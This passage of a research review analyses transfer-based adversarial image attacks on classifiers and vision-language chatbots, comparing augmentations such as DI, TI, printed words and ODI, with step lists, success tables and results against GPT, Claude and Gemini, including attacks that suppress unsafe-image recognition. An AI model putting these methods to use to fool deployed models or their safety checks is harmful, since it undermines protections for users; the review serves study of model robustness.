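Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, offer another way to think about TI. They keep the photograph still and shift only the perturbation. Their "local invariance" is the share of small shifts after which the perturbation still fools the surrogate, and attacks with more of it tended to transfer better between classifiers. Their method, LI-Boost, averages the gradient over $N$ random shifts $\Gamma_n$ of the perturbation:

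$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_\delta J\big(F(x + \Gamma_n(\delta)),\, y\big)$$

If the gradient stays roughly the same when only the perturbation moves, this average reduces to a blur like TI's. That assumption is more plausible than TI's because most of the surrogate's input stays the same. Liu and Wang report that LI-Boost strengthens other attacks against both classifiers and vision-language models.

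### How printed words work

Random printed words, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, had the highest success rate on nine of the thirteen victims. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random noun from a dictionary and print it on a copy of the current adversarial image.
2. Run the surrogate on that copy and compute the loss for the target word.
3. Trace the gradient back to the pixels, take one sign step on the image without the printed noun, and clip the result to the budget.
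4. Discard the copy and start again with a new noun.

The victim model receives the perturbed photograph with no readable text on it, unlike in a typographic attack, which uses a visible word on the picture to mislead a model that can read.

The printed words probably help by competing with the target word. A chatbot that describes a photo with "table" printed across it tends to mention a table, so the perturbation has to overcome a different distraction at every step to make the surrogate write the target word. A victim with another language model will have different tendencies, and a perturbation that has already overcome a thousand distractions may overcome those too. Three printed words worked better than one, which fits this explanation. Nouns and verbs did slightly better than adjectives.

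The pasted-patch method inserts a piece of another photograph instead of a word. It more than doubles attack success on MiniGPT-4, where DI helps little, but adds nothing on InstructBLIP.

### The second task reverses the order

In the second task, the target word is "unknown". Cheng and colleagues present this task as a way to protect private photographs, since a chatbot that answers "unknown" reveals nothing. They measure success by CLIPScore, where lower means a stronger attack, rather than by how often the word appears.

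| Augmentation | BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B | BLIP-2 (4) | MiniGPT-4 (2) | LLaVA (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 23.6 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 26.8 |
| None | 17.0 | 17.2 | 18.9 | 21.2 |
| DI | 20.7 | 21.1 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| TI | 20.6 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| SIA | 19.7 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 20.6 |
| SI | 18.0 | 18.2 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Admix | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| Brightness change | 15.7 | 15.8 | 17.3 | 19.8 |
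| Printed words | 15.5 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Pasted patch | 15.4 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 19.1 |

DI was the best of the older methods on BLIP-2 in the first task, but it is the worst of all the methods in this one. On BLIP-2, adding it removes more than half of the plain attack's effect, and TI is nearly as bad. Brightness changes, pasted patches and printed words strengthen the attack on every model family in the table.

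The table omits InstructBLIP because its numbers are unreliable. Without augmentation, the version with a T5 language model scores 19.29 in the main experiment but between 16.1 and 16.2 in three follow-up tests, while its score with DI stays near 18.5 throughout. DI therefore seems to help this victim in the main experiment and hurt it in the follow-up tests.

### Does CLIPScore fit the goal?

The two tasks differ in both the target word and the measure, so either could have caused the reversal. CLIPScore gives credit for any reply that doesn't fit the photograph, whether or not it contains "unknown". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "unknown" scores 15, a wrong description 17 and a correct one 24. A scattershot attack on 100 images might produce 10 replies of "unknown", 80 wrong descriptions and 10 correct ones. A more focused attack might produce 40 replies of "unknown" and leave the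 other 60 descriptions correct. Their average scores are

$$\frac{10(15) + 80(17) + 10(24)}{100} = 17.5, \qquad \frac{40(15) + 60(24)}{100} = 20.4$$

The focused attack reaches its goal four times as often but looks clearly weaker by average CLIPScore. These averages are close to the real ones for no augmentation and for DI, so DI could be making the target word more common while making CLIPScore worse. Results for both measures on the same task would settle this, but Cheng and colleagues don't report them.

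Gu and colleagues ran a test close to the missing one. They also used "unknown" as the target, with BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 MSCOCO images. They counted a success only when the reply matched the target exactly or, for MiniGPT-4, whose replies are longer, when the first sentence did. By this measure, DI and SIA improved transfer, but momentum did not. This makes CLIPScore the more likely cause of the reversal. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Gu and colleagues used 2,000 steps and prompts that asked for a one-word answer, which makes "unknown" a more natural reply.

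The target word itself has a large effect on the success rate. In Gu and colleagues' tests, attacks targeting "cat" succeeded up to 98% of the time on some victim models, far more often than attacks targeting "unknown" or a sentence such as "I am sorry". Chatbots often write "cat" about ordinary photographs but hardly ever write "unknown". The success rate for one target word is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

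CLIPScore is a reasonable measure for the stated purpose of protecting private photographs, because a wrong description hides the contents as well as "unknown" does. By that measure, DI and TI make the protection worse. Pushing an image away from its own description would probably hide its contents better than pushing it toward one particular word.

### Does adding meaning matter more than changing pixels?

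Cheng and colleagues sort augmentations into two groups. DI, TI, SI, SIA and brightness changes alter pixels without adding anything new to the scene. Admix, pasted patches and printed words add a second object or idea. They conclude that augmentations that add meaning tend to be more effective.

Part of their support is a measure called the Multi-semantic Angular Deviation Score. They run 300 altered versions of an image per method through the vision encoder and plot the features in two dimensions. For each method, they find the average direction $\mu$ in which the features move away from the original image. The score of a semantic method $m$ is its average angle from the $N$ pixel-level methods:

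$$\text{score}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|\arg\big(e^{i(\mu_m - \mu_j)}\big)\big|$$

The exponential makes the angle go the shorter way round the circle, so 350 degrees counts as 10. If two pixel-level methods move the features at 10 and 30 degrees and a semantic method moves them at 80, the semantic method's score is the average of the differences, 70 and 50, which is 60 degrees. Of the three semantic methods, Admix has the lowest score, followed by pasted patches and then printed words.

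The score shows that the methods differ, but it predicts transfer poorly. It doesn't measure how far the features move, and a two-dimensional plot discards most of the encoder's output. In the "suicide" task, the score predicts that pasted patches will beat Admix, but their average success rate across all thirteen victims is 18.5%, compared with 25.7% for Admix.

The attack results don't clearly separate the two groups either. DI, a pixel-level method, averages 24.6% over the thirteen victims, almost the same as Admix and well ahead of pasted patches, which it beats on ten victims. It beats Admix on six of the eight victims with EVA-CLIP encoders and ties on a seventh, but Admix wins on all five LLaVA models. In the "unknown" task, a plain brightness change beats Admix on ten victims.

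Admix fits poorly in the semantic group because the second photograph it adds is so faint. In an example with a cat, Cheng and colleagues' heatmaps stayed on the cat under both Admix and pixel-level changes, and moved elsewhere only under printed words. The evidence supports printed words as a method, at 37.0% over all thirteen victims, but not a general rule that semantic changes work better than pixel-level ones, because most of the semantic group's advantage in the "suicide" task comes from printed words.

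### How stable are these differences?

Users won't all type "describe the image", so Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 100 rewordings of that prompt. The averages on BLIP-2 hardly changed. DI went from 36.1% to 38.9% and printed words from 53.8% to 51.7%, though on the OPT-2.7B version DI slightly overtook printed words. On InstructBLIP, DI fell from 37.1% to 27.5% and printed words from 62.0% to 48.2%. InstructBLIP's Q-Former, unlike BLIP-2's, uses the user's instruction when extracting visual information, so a new prompt changes what reaches the language model. Varying the prompt during the attack is a natural response, and with varied prompts printed words still beat the unaugmented attack on all thirteen victims.

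Cheng and colleagues also tested two defences and found that neither did much to the attacks. But the blur they used is a Gaussian three pixels wide with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that figure is in pixels, as is usual, each neighbouring pixel has a weight relative to the centre of

$$e^{-1/(2 \cdot 0.1^2)} = e^{-50} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}$$

This leaves the image unchanged, so the test doesn't measure the effect of blurring, but it accidentally repeats the main experiment. For the eleven victims outside the InstructBLIP family, success rates in the "suicide" task changed by less than five percentage points for every augmentation. The gaps between DI, TI, SIA and Admix on BLIP-2 are therefore too small to rank the four, while the lead of printed words there is far too large to be due to chance. On InstructBLIP with T5, DI's success rate fell from 41.5% to 12.6%. The blur can't explain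 that drop, so something else must have changed between the runs, which is another reason not to rely on the InstructBLIP figures.

The noise defence was weak, with a standard deviation of 0.005, or about one pixel level, against a perturbation of up to 16. It made little difference to any method except on InstructBLIP. Malik and colleagues found that stronger noise restored much of LLaVA's performance, though the perturbations had been made on the victim model itself. Image compression can also weaken an attack. In *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success of an unaugmented targeted attack on BLIP-2 from 82.8% to 12.4%. Augmentation might help a perturbation survive compression, but Cheng and colleagues' defences were too mild to show it.

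### When augmentation loses to plain matching

The same paper by Wang and colleagues includes a newer comparison, in which heavy augmentation does badly. Its plain matching attack generates a picture from a caption, then perturbs an unrelated photograph until the surrogate encoder gives the two images similar embeddings. This attack uses no language model. The paper compares it with BSR, OPS and M-Attack, which all transform the image, M-Attack by taking random crops. The attacks run for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255, and GPT-4 judges whether the victim describes the target. The figures are targeted success rates in percent.

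| Victim | Plain image matching | OPS | BSR | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 82.8 | 34.8 | 20.8 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.0 | 34.1 | 22.0 | 9.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 81.0 | 35.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |
| LLaVA | 61.0 | 39.7 | 25.3 | 11.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72 billion parameters) | 15.6 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 4.4 |

The choice of surrogates is a likely reason. The paper gives attack settings for three encoder sizes (ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-G), the same sizes its open victims use. If each surrogate matched its victim's encoder, the attacker was almost attacking a known model, so augmentation had little overfitting to prevent and would only have made the optimisation harder. In the same paper, M-Attack beats plain matching on commercial chatbots, whose encoders are unknown.

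Augmentation helped Cheng and colleagues' attack even though their victims also share the surrogate's encoder type. The difference may be that their attack runs through the surrogate's connector and language model and can overfit to those parts as well. Gu and colleagues' attack supports this idea. At each step, it shifts the connector's attention toward a randomly chosen region instead of augmenting the image. This kind of augmentation inside the model beat DI, TI and SIA on every victim they compared. On some BLIP-2 models it succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with around 10% for the plain attack.

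The short run may also have limited the gain from augmentation. Each step uses a new random view, so 100 steps leave little time to find a perturbation that works across all the views. Attacks on retrieval models gained more from SIA when they ran longer, and Cheng and colleagues used ten times as many steps with twice the budget.

The right baseline is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues write that BSR and OPS align the image with a target embedding, which could be that of the generated picture or of the caption. Plain matching with the caption reached only 27.6% on LLaVA and 4.1% on LLaVA-NeXT. If that is the right baseline, OPS helps on both models and BSR helps on LLaVA-NeXT, but plain matching still scores much higher than either on the other three models.

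None of these chatbot comparisons includes SSA, although it outperformed DI, SI and Admix on classifiers. Under Cheng and colleagues' classification, SSA is a pixel-level method and should be less effective than printed words. Running SSA on chatbots would be a good test of that classification, ideally recording the CLIPScore of every reply and whether it contains the target word.

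## Do the gains carry over to commercial chatbots?

Liang and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on a ResNet-50, a classifier with no language training, also work on commercial chatbots. They showed 100 attacked photographs to Qwen2-VL, Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o, and asked a yes/no question and an open question about each. Adding DI and TI to attacks that already used other augmentations raised success in almost every case, but most of the gain was on GPT-4o.

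The first two columns of numbers in the table are average success rates over the three chatbots, in percent. The last three show how many percentage points DI and TI added on each chatbot. PIA-Mix is a version of PIA that takes about half its views from SID.

| Attack | Alone | With DI and TI | Qwen2-VL | Claude-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 64.0 | 70.3 | +3 | +3 | +13 |
| BSR | 62.0 | 67.3 | +2 | +1 | +13 |
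| SID | 66.0 | 72.3 | +2 | +5 | +12 |
| PIA | 69.0 | 75.0 | +5 | +1 | +12 |
| PIA-Mix | 75.0 | 79.3 | +2 | +3 | +8 |

Averaged over the five attacks, DI and TI add almost 12 points on GPT-4o and less than 3 on each of the other two chatbots. On the yes/no question, they add about 10 points on GPT-4o and 2 on the others. GPT-4o was the hardest of the three to fool, so attacks on it had the most room to improve. That can't fully explain the difference, because attacks on Claude-3.5 started at only 49% to 59% on the yes/no question, and DI and TI still added just 2 points.

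On classifiers, the same addition raised the average attack success rate by 6.0 points for SIA, 3.2 for SID and 2.4 for PIA-Mix, so the gains seem to carry over to chatbots. The gains for SID and PIA-Mix look larger on chatbots, probably because success rates on several of the classifiers were already close to 100%.

### What can 100 images show?

A success rate of 70% on 100 images has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Comparing two attacks on the same images is usually more precise, because only the images on which they differ matter. If $b$ images fool the chatbot only under the second attack and $c$ only under the first, the difference in success rate is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is roughly

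$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Liang and colleagues don't report $b$ and $c$, so the values here are invented for illustration. If $b = 19$ and $c = 6$, the second attack leads by 13 points with a standard error of 4.8, so the lead is probably real. If $b = 11$ and $c = 8$, it leads by 3 points with a standard error of 4.3, which could easily be due to chance.

The gain on GPT-4o is fairly convincing, but most of the gaps between methods are not. On average, PIA leads SID by 3 points and SIA leads BSR by 2. Averaging over three chatbots makes these comparisons somewhat more reliable, but less so than using 300 different photographs would.

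Across five attacks, three chatbots and two questions, DI and TI raised success in 29 of 30 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. The comparisons aren't independent, since they use the same photographs and similar attacks.

### Which comparisons are missing?

The experiment has no results for clean images. ImageNet's labels are often very specific, and a chatbot that calls a terrier "a dog" may count as fooled even though it would have given the same answer without the attack. Suppose the chatbots misname 30 of the 100 photographs both before and after the attack. Only 34 of SIA's 64 successes would then be due to the attack, or 49% of the 70 photographs that the chatbots first named correctly. With DI and TI, the figure would be 58%. Ordinary naming errors would thus inflate the attacks' success rates but understate the gain from DI and TI, which would be 9 points instead of 6.

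Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 chest X-rays from four diagnostic categories, and GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of them. This rate is hard to interpret because they give no error rate for the clean X-rays, and random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. Their test with ten everyday categories is much more informative. GPT-4o misclassified 2.2% of the clean images and 32.0% of the attacked ones.

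Errors on clean images can be common even in ordinary question answering. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial chatbots questions about photographs and scored their answers against those of human annotators. The average score was only 60.7% on clean images and fell to 16.1% under their attack, so most of the damage in this case clearly came from the perturbation.

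Every attack in Liang and colleagues' chatbot test also uses augmentation. SIA, BSR, SID, PIA and PIA-Mix all average over 20 views before DI and TI are added, so the experiment measures what two older methods add to heavy augmentation. It can't show how much SIA or PIA adds to plain MI on a chatbot, or separate the effect of DI from that of TI, because the two always appear together.

### How much do DI and an ensemble add together?

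Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks on commercial chatbots, all using DI and three CLIP encoders as surrogates. Their own Grounding-Driven Attack concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the image that matter most to its caption. VT-Attack disturbs the encoder's patch features, the relations between them, and the overall meaning. The table shows the percentage of captions that, according to a judge model, no longer fit the clean image.

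| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the clean image's features | 45.7 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| Away from the caption | 52.0 | 45.6 | 59.0 |
| VT-Attack | 64.3 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| Grounding-Driven Attack | 80.0 | 66.8 | 81.7 |

The first attack comes from a 2023 study of Google's Bard by Dong, Chen and colleagues, one of the early transfer tests on a commercial chatbot. It combined SSA with an ensemble of surrogates, so input augmentation has been part of this research from early on. Zhang and colleagues describe their version only as pushing the image's features away from those of the clean image, with DI added, so we can infer little about SSA from its position in the table.

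All four attacks use DI and the same surrogates, so the differences between them come from other parts of the attacks. Success on GPT-5.4 ranges from 53.3% to 81.7%, so what the attacker chooses to disrupt evidently matters a great deal. The newer GPT-5.4 was also no harder to fool than GPT-4o, since three of the four attacks did better on it.

The appendix's experiments vary the loss, the surrogate, the perturbation budget, the number of steps and the caption, but not DI. The closest thing to an ablation is the Grounding-Driven Attack's default form, which uses one CLIP surrogate and no DI, and succeeded on 16.6% of images against GPT-4o and 12.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. DI and the ensemble together appear to add 63 points against GPT-4o and 54 against Gemini. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 in the default form raised success only to about 20%, so the two additions help much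 more than a stronger perturbation.

Nobody has measured how much of this gain comes from DI and how much from the extra surrogates. Nie and colleagues kept the augmentation fixed in a different attack and found that success on six commercial chatbots rose from 60.0% with one surrogate to 81.4% with three. The ensemble could account for a large part of the gain here too, which would fit the evidence that encoders differ in which parts of an image they rely on. But subtracting that 21-point increase from the 63-point gain here wouldn't give DI's share, because augmentation and other changes to an attack often reinforce each other, as SIA and extra steps did in attacks on retrieval models.

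### What do the ablations isolate?

Zhang and colleagues' experiments include one comparison with and without a method related to augmentation. The method, PatchOut, was designed for vision transformers and ignores a random selection of patches at each step, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on any fixed set of them. Zhang and colleagues added it to PNA, another transformer attack, with a single surrogate. On GPT-4o, PatchOut raised classification errors from 9.6% to 11.4% and question-answering errors from 38.0% to 38.4%. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it lowered classification errors from 16.6% to 16.0% and raised question-answering errors from 34.6% to 35.8%. None of these changes is large enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dropping patches leaves the perturbation too thin in the regions that chatbots rely on.

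Nie and colleagues varied the number of views, each a random crop enlarged to full size. Their attack is targeted and succeeds only if the judge gives a similarity score above 0.5. The figures are success rates in percent, and the average also includes Grok, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

| Views per step | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 71.7 |
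| 5 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 75.2 |
| 8 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 77.3 |
| 10 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 81.4 |

More views help on average, and they seem to help most on GPT-5.4. With three, five and eight views, the success rates on individual chatbots are all whole percentages, which suggests that those runs used about 100 images. The ten-view results match the main experiment, which used 1,000. The rise in the average from 77.3% with eight views to 81.4% with ten may therefore partly reflect the different images. Between three and eight views, where the images were probably the same, the average rises by 5.6 points, though success on individual chatbots sometimes falls as views are added.

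The experiment starts at three views, so it doesn't show what the first view adds. In the same tests, M-Attack, which takes a single random crop per step, averaged 39.7% on the six chatbots. Its successor by Zhao and colleagues, which averages over several crops, reached 69.2%. But the successor also uses a fourth surrogate and treats the target image differently, so the 30-point difference can't be attributed to the extra views alone.

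Nie and colleagues also vary the surrogate itself, by randomly switching off some of its internal signals at each step. This raised average success from 71.2% to 81.4%. Augmentation inside the model had also worked well against open chatbots. The gain depends heavily on how the attack schedules the randomness, since three other schedules reached only 72.7% to 75.8%. These runs also seem to have used the smaller set of images.

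*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) has the most direct ablation of an ordinary augmentation. It tests photometric changes, which alter an image's appearance without moving anything in it, on three commercial chatbots from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. Targeted success improved on all three. This agrees with the results on open chatbots, where random brightness changes helped even though SI's much darker copies did not. It also suggests that augmentation can help without shifting the image relative to the encoder's patch grid. Because the experiment used only 100 pairs of source and target images per chatbot, it is better evidence that photometric changes help than of how much they help.

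Other recent work keeps the augmentation fixed. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares its attack with seven others on 15 victim models, using the same 1,000 image pairs. All three of its CLIP surrogates receive the same kind of random crops. The comparison is large and careful, but it can't show what the crops contribute because it only compares whole attacks.

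*Omni-Attack* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines cropping, padding and simulated compression, and gives each surrogate a different view. An ablation in its supplement varies the area the attack may perturb, rather than the augmentation, when the goal is to make a chatbot misread text. When the attack perturbed only the area around the relevant text, it succeeded 38.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 19.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it could perturb the whole image, the rates fell to 1.5% and zero, even with augmentation. Hu and colleagues suggest that a perturbation spread over a large area may also change other information in the picture.

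*Omni-Attack* also has a stricter definition of success on ordinary photographs than earlier work. It counts an attack as failed if the chatbot's description contains both the original object and the target. In one example, the chatbot described a freight car, as the attacker wanted, but also a panel about the history of a church, which came from the original photograph of a memorial plaque. Earlier attacks scored substantially lower under this rule than in their own papers. Nie and colleagues' scoring is more lenient because it gives a high similarity score to a description with extra details as long as they don't contradict the target. A success rate from one of these papers therefore can't serve as the missing baseline for another.

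### Does unknown preprocessing make augmentation more important?

Before a commercial chatbot's encoder receives an image, the service may resize it, compress it or cut it into tiles. Each of these steps can weaken a perturbation, and an attacker without access to the service doesn't know which steps happen or in what order.

Resizing mostly harms fine patterns. If one pixel is 8 levels too bright and its neighbour 8 levels too dark, shrinking the image to half its width averages them, and the perturbation disappears. If both are 8 levels too bright, the perturbation survives unchanged. TI's blur makes neighbouring pixels more likely to shift in the same direction, and DI favours perturbations that still work after a resize.

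JPEG compression works on frequencies. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, and rounds every frequency component to a multiple of a fixed step:

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

If the step $q$ is 10, JPEG stores a component with the value 42 as 40. A perturbation that raises the component to 44 has no effect, because 44 is also stored as 40, while one that raises it to 46 is exaggerated, because 46 is stored as 50. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns than for broad ones, so compression, like resizing, tends to preserve smooth perturbations.

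There is good evidence that compression weakens attacks. Zhang and colleagues took images from the default form of the Grounding-Driven Attack, which uses neither DI nor an ensemble, and preprocessed them in several ways before passing them to the chatbots. The figures are success rates in percent. Bit-depth reduction limits the number of brightness levels, and DiffPure is the generator-based defence from the classifier benchmark.

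| Preprocessing | LLaVA | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 51.2 | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| JPEG | 34.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| DiffPure | 31.0 | 12.6 | 10.4 |

JPEG compression halved the attack's success rate on GPT-4o and cut it by more than a third on LLaVA. On both commercial chatbots, it lowered the success rate more than DiffPure, which takes far more computation. But success rates on the commercial chatbots are so low that some of the remaining "successes" may be captions the judge would also have rejected for a clean image. Any compression the services apply themselves is in addition to the compression in this test.

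How well a perturbation survives also depends on how the attacker made it. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) compares two attacks on LanguageBind, an encoder that places several kinds of media in one shared space. After a Gaussian blur, the paper's own attack, PTA, succeeded at retrieval 89.3% of the time, and an older attack 12.4%. After random shifts, rotations or similar changes, the rates were 63.1% and 11.0%. JPEG compression weakened both attacks the most, with rates of 52.2% and 9.9%. However, the two attacks differ in much more than augmentation, and LanguageBind is not a chatbot.

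An attacker can prepare for compression by including it among the transformations, as *Omni-Attack* does. The rounding step in real JPEG has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attack uses a differentiable approximation. This should help perturbations survive compression, although averaging over noisy copies didn't make attacks on LLaVA immune to noise.

It is therefore plausible, but untested, that augmentation matters more for commercial chatbots. A direct test would run one attack with and without DI and give the chatbot each image both compressed and uncompressed. If DI adds more points on the compressed images, then it works partly by helping the attack survive preprocessing. The large gain from DI and TI on GPT-4o would fit this explanation, but it could equally come from GPT-4o's encoder, which the attacker knows just as little about.

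### Which generations of chatbot have researchers tested?

The experiment that adds DI and TI covers only GPT-4o, Claude-3.5 and Qwen2-VL. Some versions of Qwen2-VL have public weights, so it is a weaker example of a closed system. PatchOut's results come from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Omni-Attack* tests models of about the same age, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The ablation of the number of views covers more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its Gemini model is the small Flash-Lite version of Gemini 3.1. The paper with the photometric ablation covers the newest models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its complete attack averaged 85.5% over six commercial chatbots.

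Nie and colleagues also ran side tests on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One tested whether the chatbots could recognise unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. GPT-5.5 recognised an average of 76.3% of the clean unsafe images but only 9.1% of the attacked ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Ordinary errors can't explain these drops, because the clean images provide a baseline. More reasoning didn't reliably protect the chatbots. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at length.

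These side tests show that attacks built with augmentation still work on models from 2026, but they don't include attacks without augmentation for comparison. None of the ablations covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were offering by December 2026. No one has measured how well the attacks work on those models or how much augmentation contributes.

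## Do targeted attacks need augmentation more than untargeted ones?

Augmentation may not help targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. In the closest matched test on classifiers, DI changed the odds of success by a similar factor for both. But targeted attacks succeed far less often, so augmentation can take them from never reaching the target to reaching it half the time.

### Leaving a region and reaching one

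A classifier divides possible images into regions, one for each label. An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of the correct region, so with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, any of the other 999 will do. A targeted attack has to move the image into one chosen region, which may be far away and may lie in a different direction for the victim than for the surrogate. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the low success of targeted attacks to these differences between the two models' decision boundaries.

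Targeted attacks are clearly harder when the target label is further from the clean image. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021), in *On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Targeted Attacks* (not the paper by Ren and colleagues with the same main title), varied how highly the target label ranked for the clean image. Their best attack succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the second-ranked label and 52.8% when it was the last of 1,000.

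Suppose a perturbation has length $r$, and θ is the angle between its direction and the victim's most direct route to a boundary at distance $b$. If the boundary is roughly flat, the perturbation crosses it when

$$r\cos\theta > b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \cos\theta > b/r$$

At $r = 20$, an untargeted attack needs a cosine of 0.1 if the nearest wrong label is 2 units away, and a targeted attack needs 0.4 if its target is 8 units away. In the rough calculation for M-Attack-V2, averaging ten crops raised the cosine with the part of the gradient common to all crops from about 0.15 to 0.44. If that common part is what transfers, one crop is enough for the untargeted attack, but the targeted attack needs the average. A target 12 units away would need a cosine of 0.6, so even the average would fail.

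Real images differ, so an attack has a success rate $P$ instead of a single cut-off. A simple way to model this is to give the attack an average strength $s$, the goal a difficulty $b$, and the images a spread $h$:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{(s-b)/h}$$

The left side is the odds of success. If augmentation raises $s$ by Δ, it multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta/h}$, however difficult the goal is. Doubling the odds raises a success rate of 50% to 67%, and a rate of 1% to about 2%. The success rate for the harder goal rises by fewer percentage points but by a larger factor, even though $s$ rose by the same amount in both cases. Apart from the effect of its low starting point, a targeted attack needs augmentation more only if augmentation multiplies its odds by a larger factor.

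### How targeted attacks on classifiers came to work

Before 2021, researchers mostly thought that targeted attacks could transfer well only if the attacker trained extra models for each target label. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that earlier tests of simpler attacks had used momentum without DI or TI, and had usually stopped after at most 20 steps. In their experiments, combining all three methods worked best, DI alone gave substantial targeted transfer, and TI or momentum alone made little difference.

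This is some evidence that targeted attacks depend more on augmentation, because in the early untargeted experiments momentum alone helped about as much as DI. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that momentum steadies the attack's direction without making it more accurate, and that DI beats TI because it draws a new transformation at every step. TI also never runs the surrogate on a transformed image, which could explain DI's advantage equally well.

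The other two changes were longer runs and a different loss. The table shows targeted success rates in percent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. All runs used DI, TI and momentum.

| Loss | Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9 | 17.3 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 42.6 | 30.4 | 4.1 |
| Logit | 20 | 29.3 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
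| Logit | 300 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.4 |

Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss. The logit loss is simply $-z_t$, where $z_t$ is the surrogate's raw score for the target. The usual explanation for its advantage, which *Everywhere Attack* (2025) repeats, is that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes as the surrogate becomes confident. Writing $p_j$ for the probability of label $j$, that gradient is

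$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x z_j\Big]$$

At $p_t = 0.99$, the factor in front has shrunk to 0.01. This shouldn't matter until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent, because MI rescales every gradient and the update keeps only signs. The two losses still differ inside the brackets, where cross-entropy keeps pushing down the labels that this surrogate ranks just behind the target, while the logit loss only raises the target. Those competing labels probably vary between models, so the perturbation may also overfit less to the surrogate with the logit loss.

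Long runs are a reason to use augmentation. Extra steps reduced the transfer of a retrieval attack without augmentation, but improved it once SIA was added. Targeted attacks need the extra steps, so they are more prone to this kind of overfitting.

Zhao, Liu and Larson offer another reason. When they removed the perturbation budget, the perturbations began to resemble the target object. They conclude that targeted transfer relies on features that both people and different models recognise, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing patterns that mean nothing to a person. Recognisable features should remain so after resizing and shifting, so DI ought to make an attack more likely to produce them.

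On Google's image-labelling service, replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss raised targeted success from 7 to 18 images out of 100 and left untargeted success at 51. Both attacks used DI, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of augmentation, but it shows that an attack can improve without raising its untargeted success rate.

### Printing the image on a pillow

Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, went well beyond resizing. Their method, ODI, starts from the observation that people can recognise a picture printed on a mug or a cushion. At each step, the attacker does the following:

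1. Pick a package, a pillow or a book at random and print the current adversarial image on a 3D model of it.
2. Choose a random distance, random lighting and camera angles of up to 35 degrees.
3. Render the object against a random background.
4. Run the surrogate on the rendered picture and trace the gradient back through the renderer to the flat image.

The victim receives only the flat image. The next table compares ODI with DI and with RDI, Zou and colleagues' version of DI that shrinks the enlarged frame back to normal size. Each method runs for 300 steps with one view per step, and all use TI, momentum and the logit loss. The first three columns show targeted success rates in percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the last shows the average over all 36 pairs of surrogate and victim.

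| Augmentation | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 71.4 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| RDI | 82.9 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 20.3 |
| ODI | 86.8 | 67.4 | 0.7 | 37.6 |

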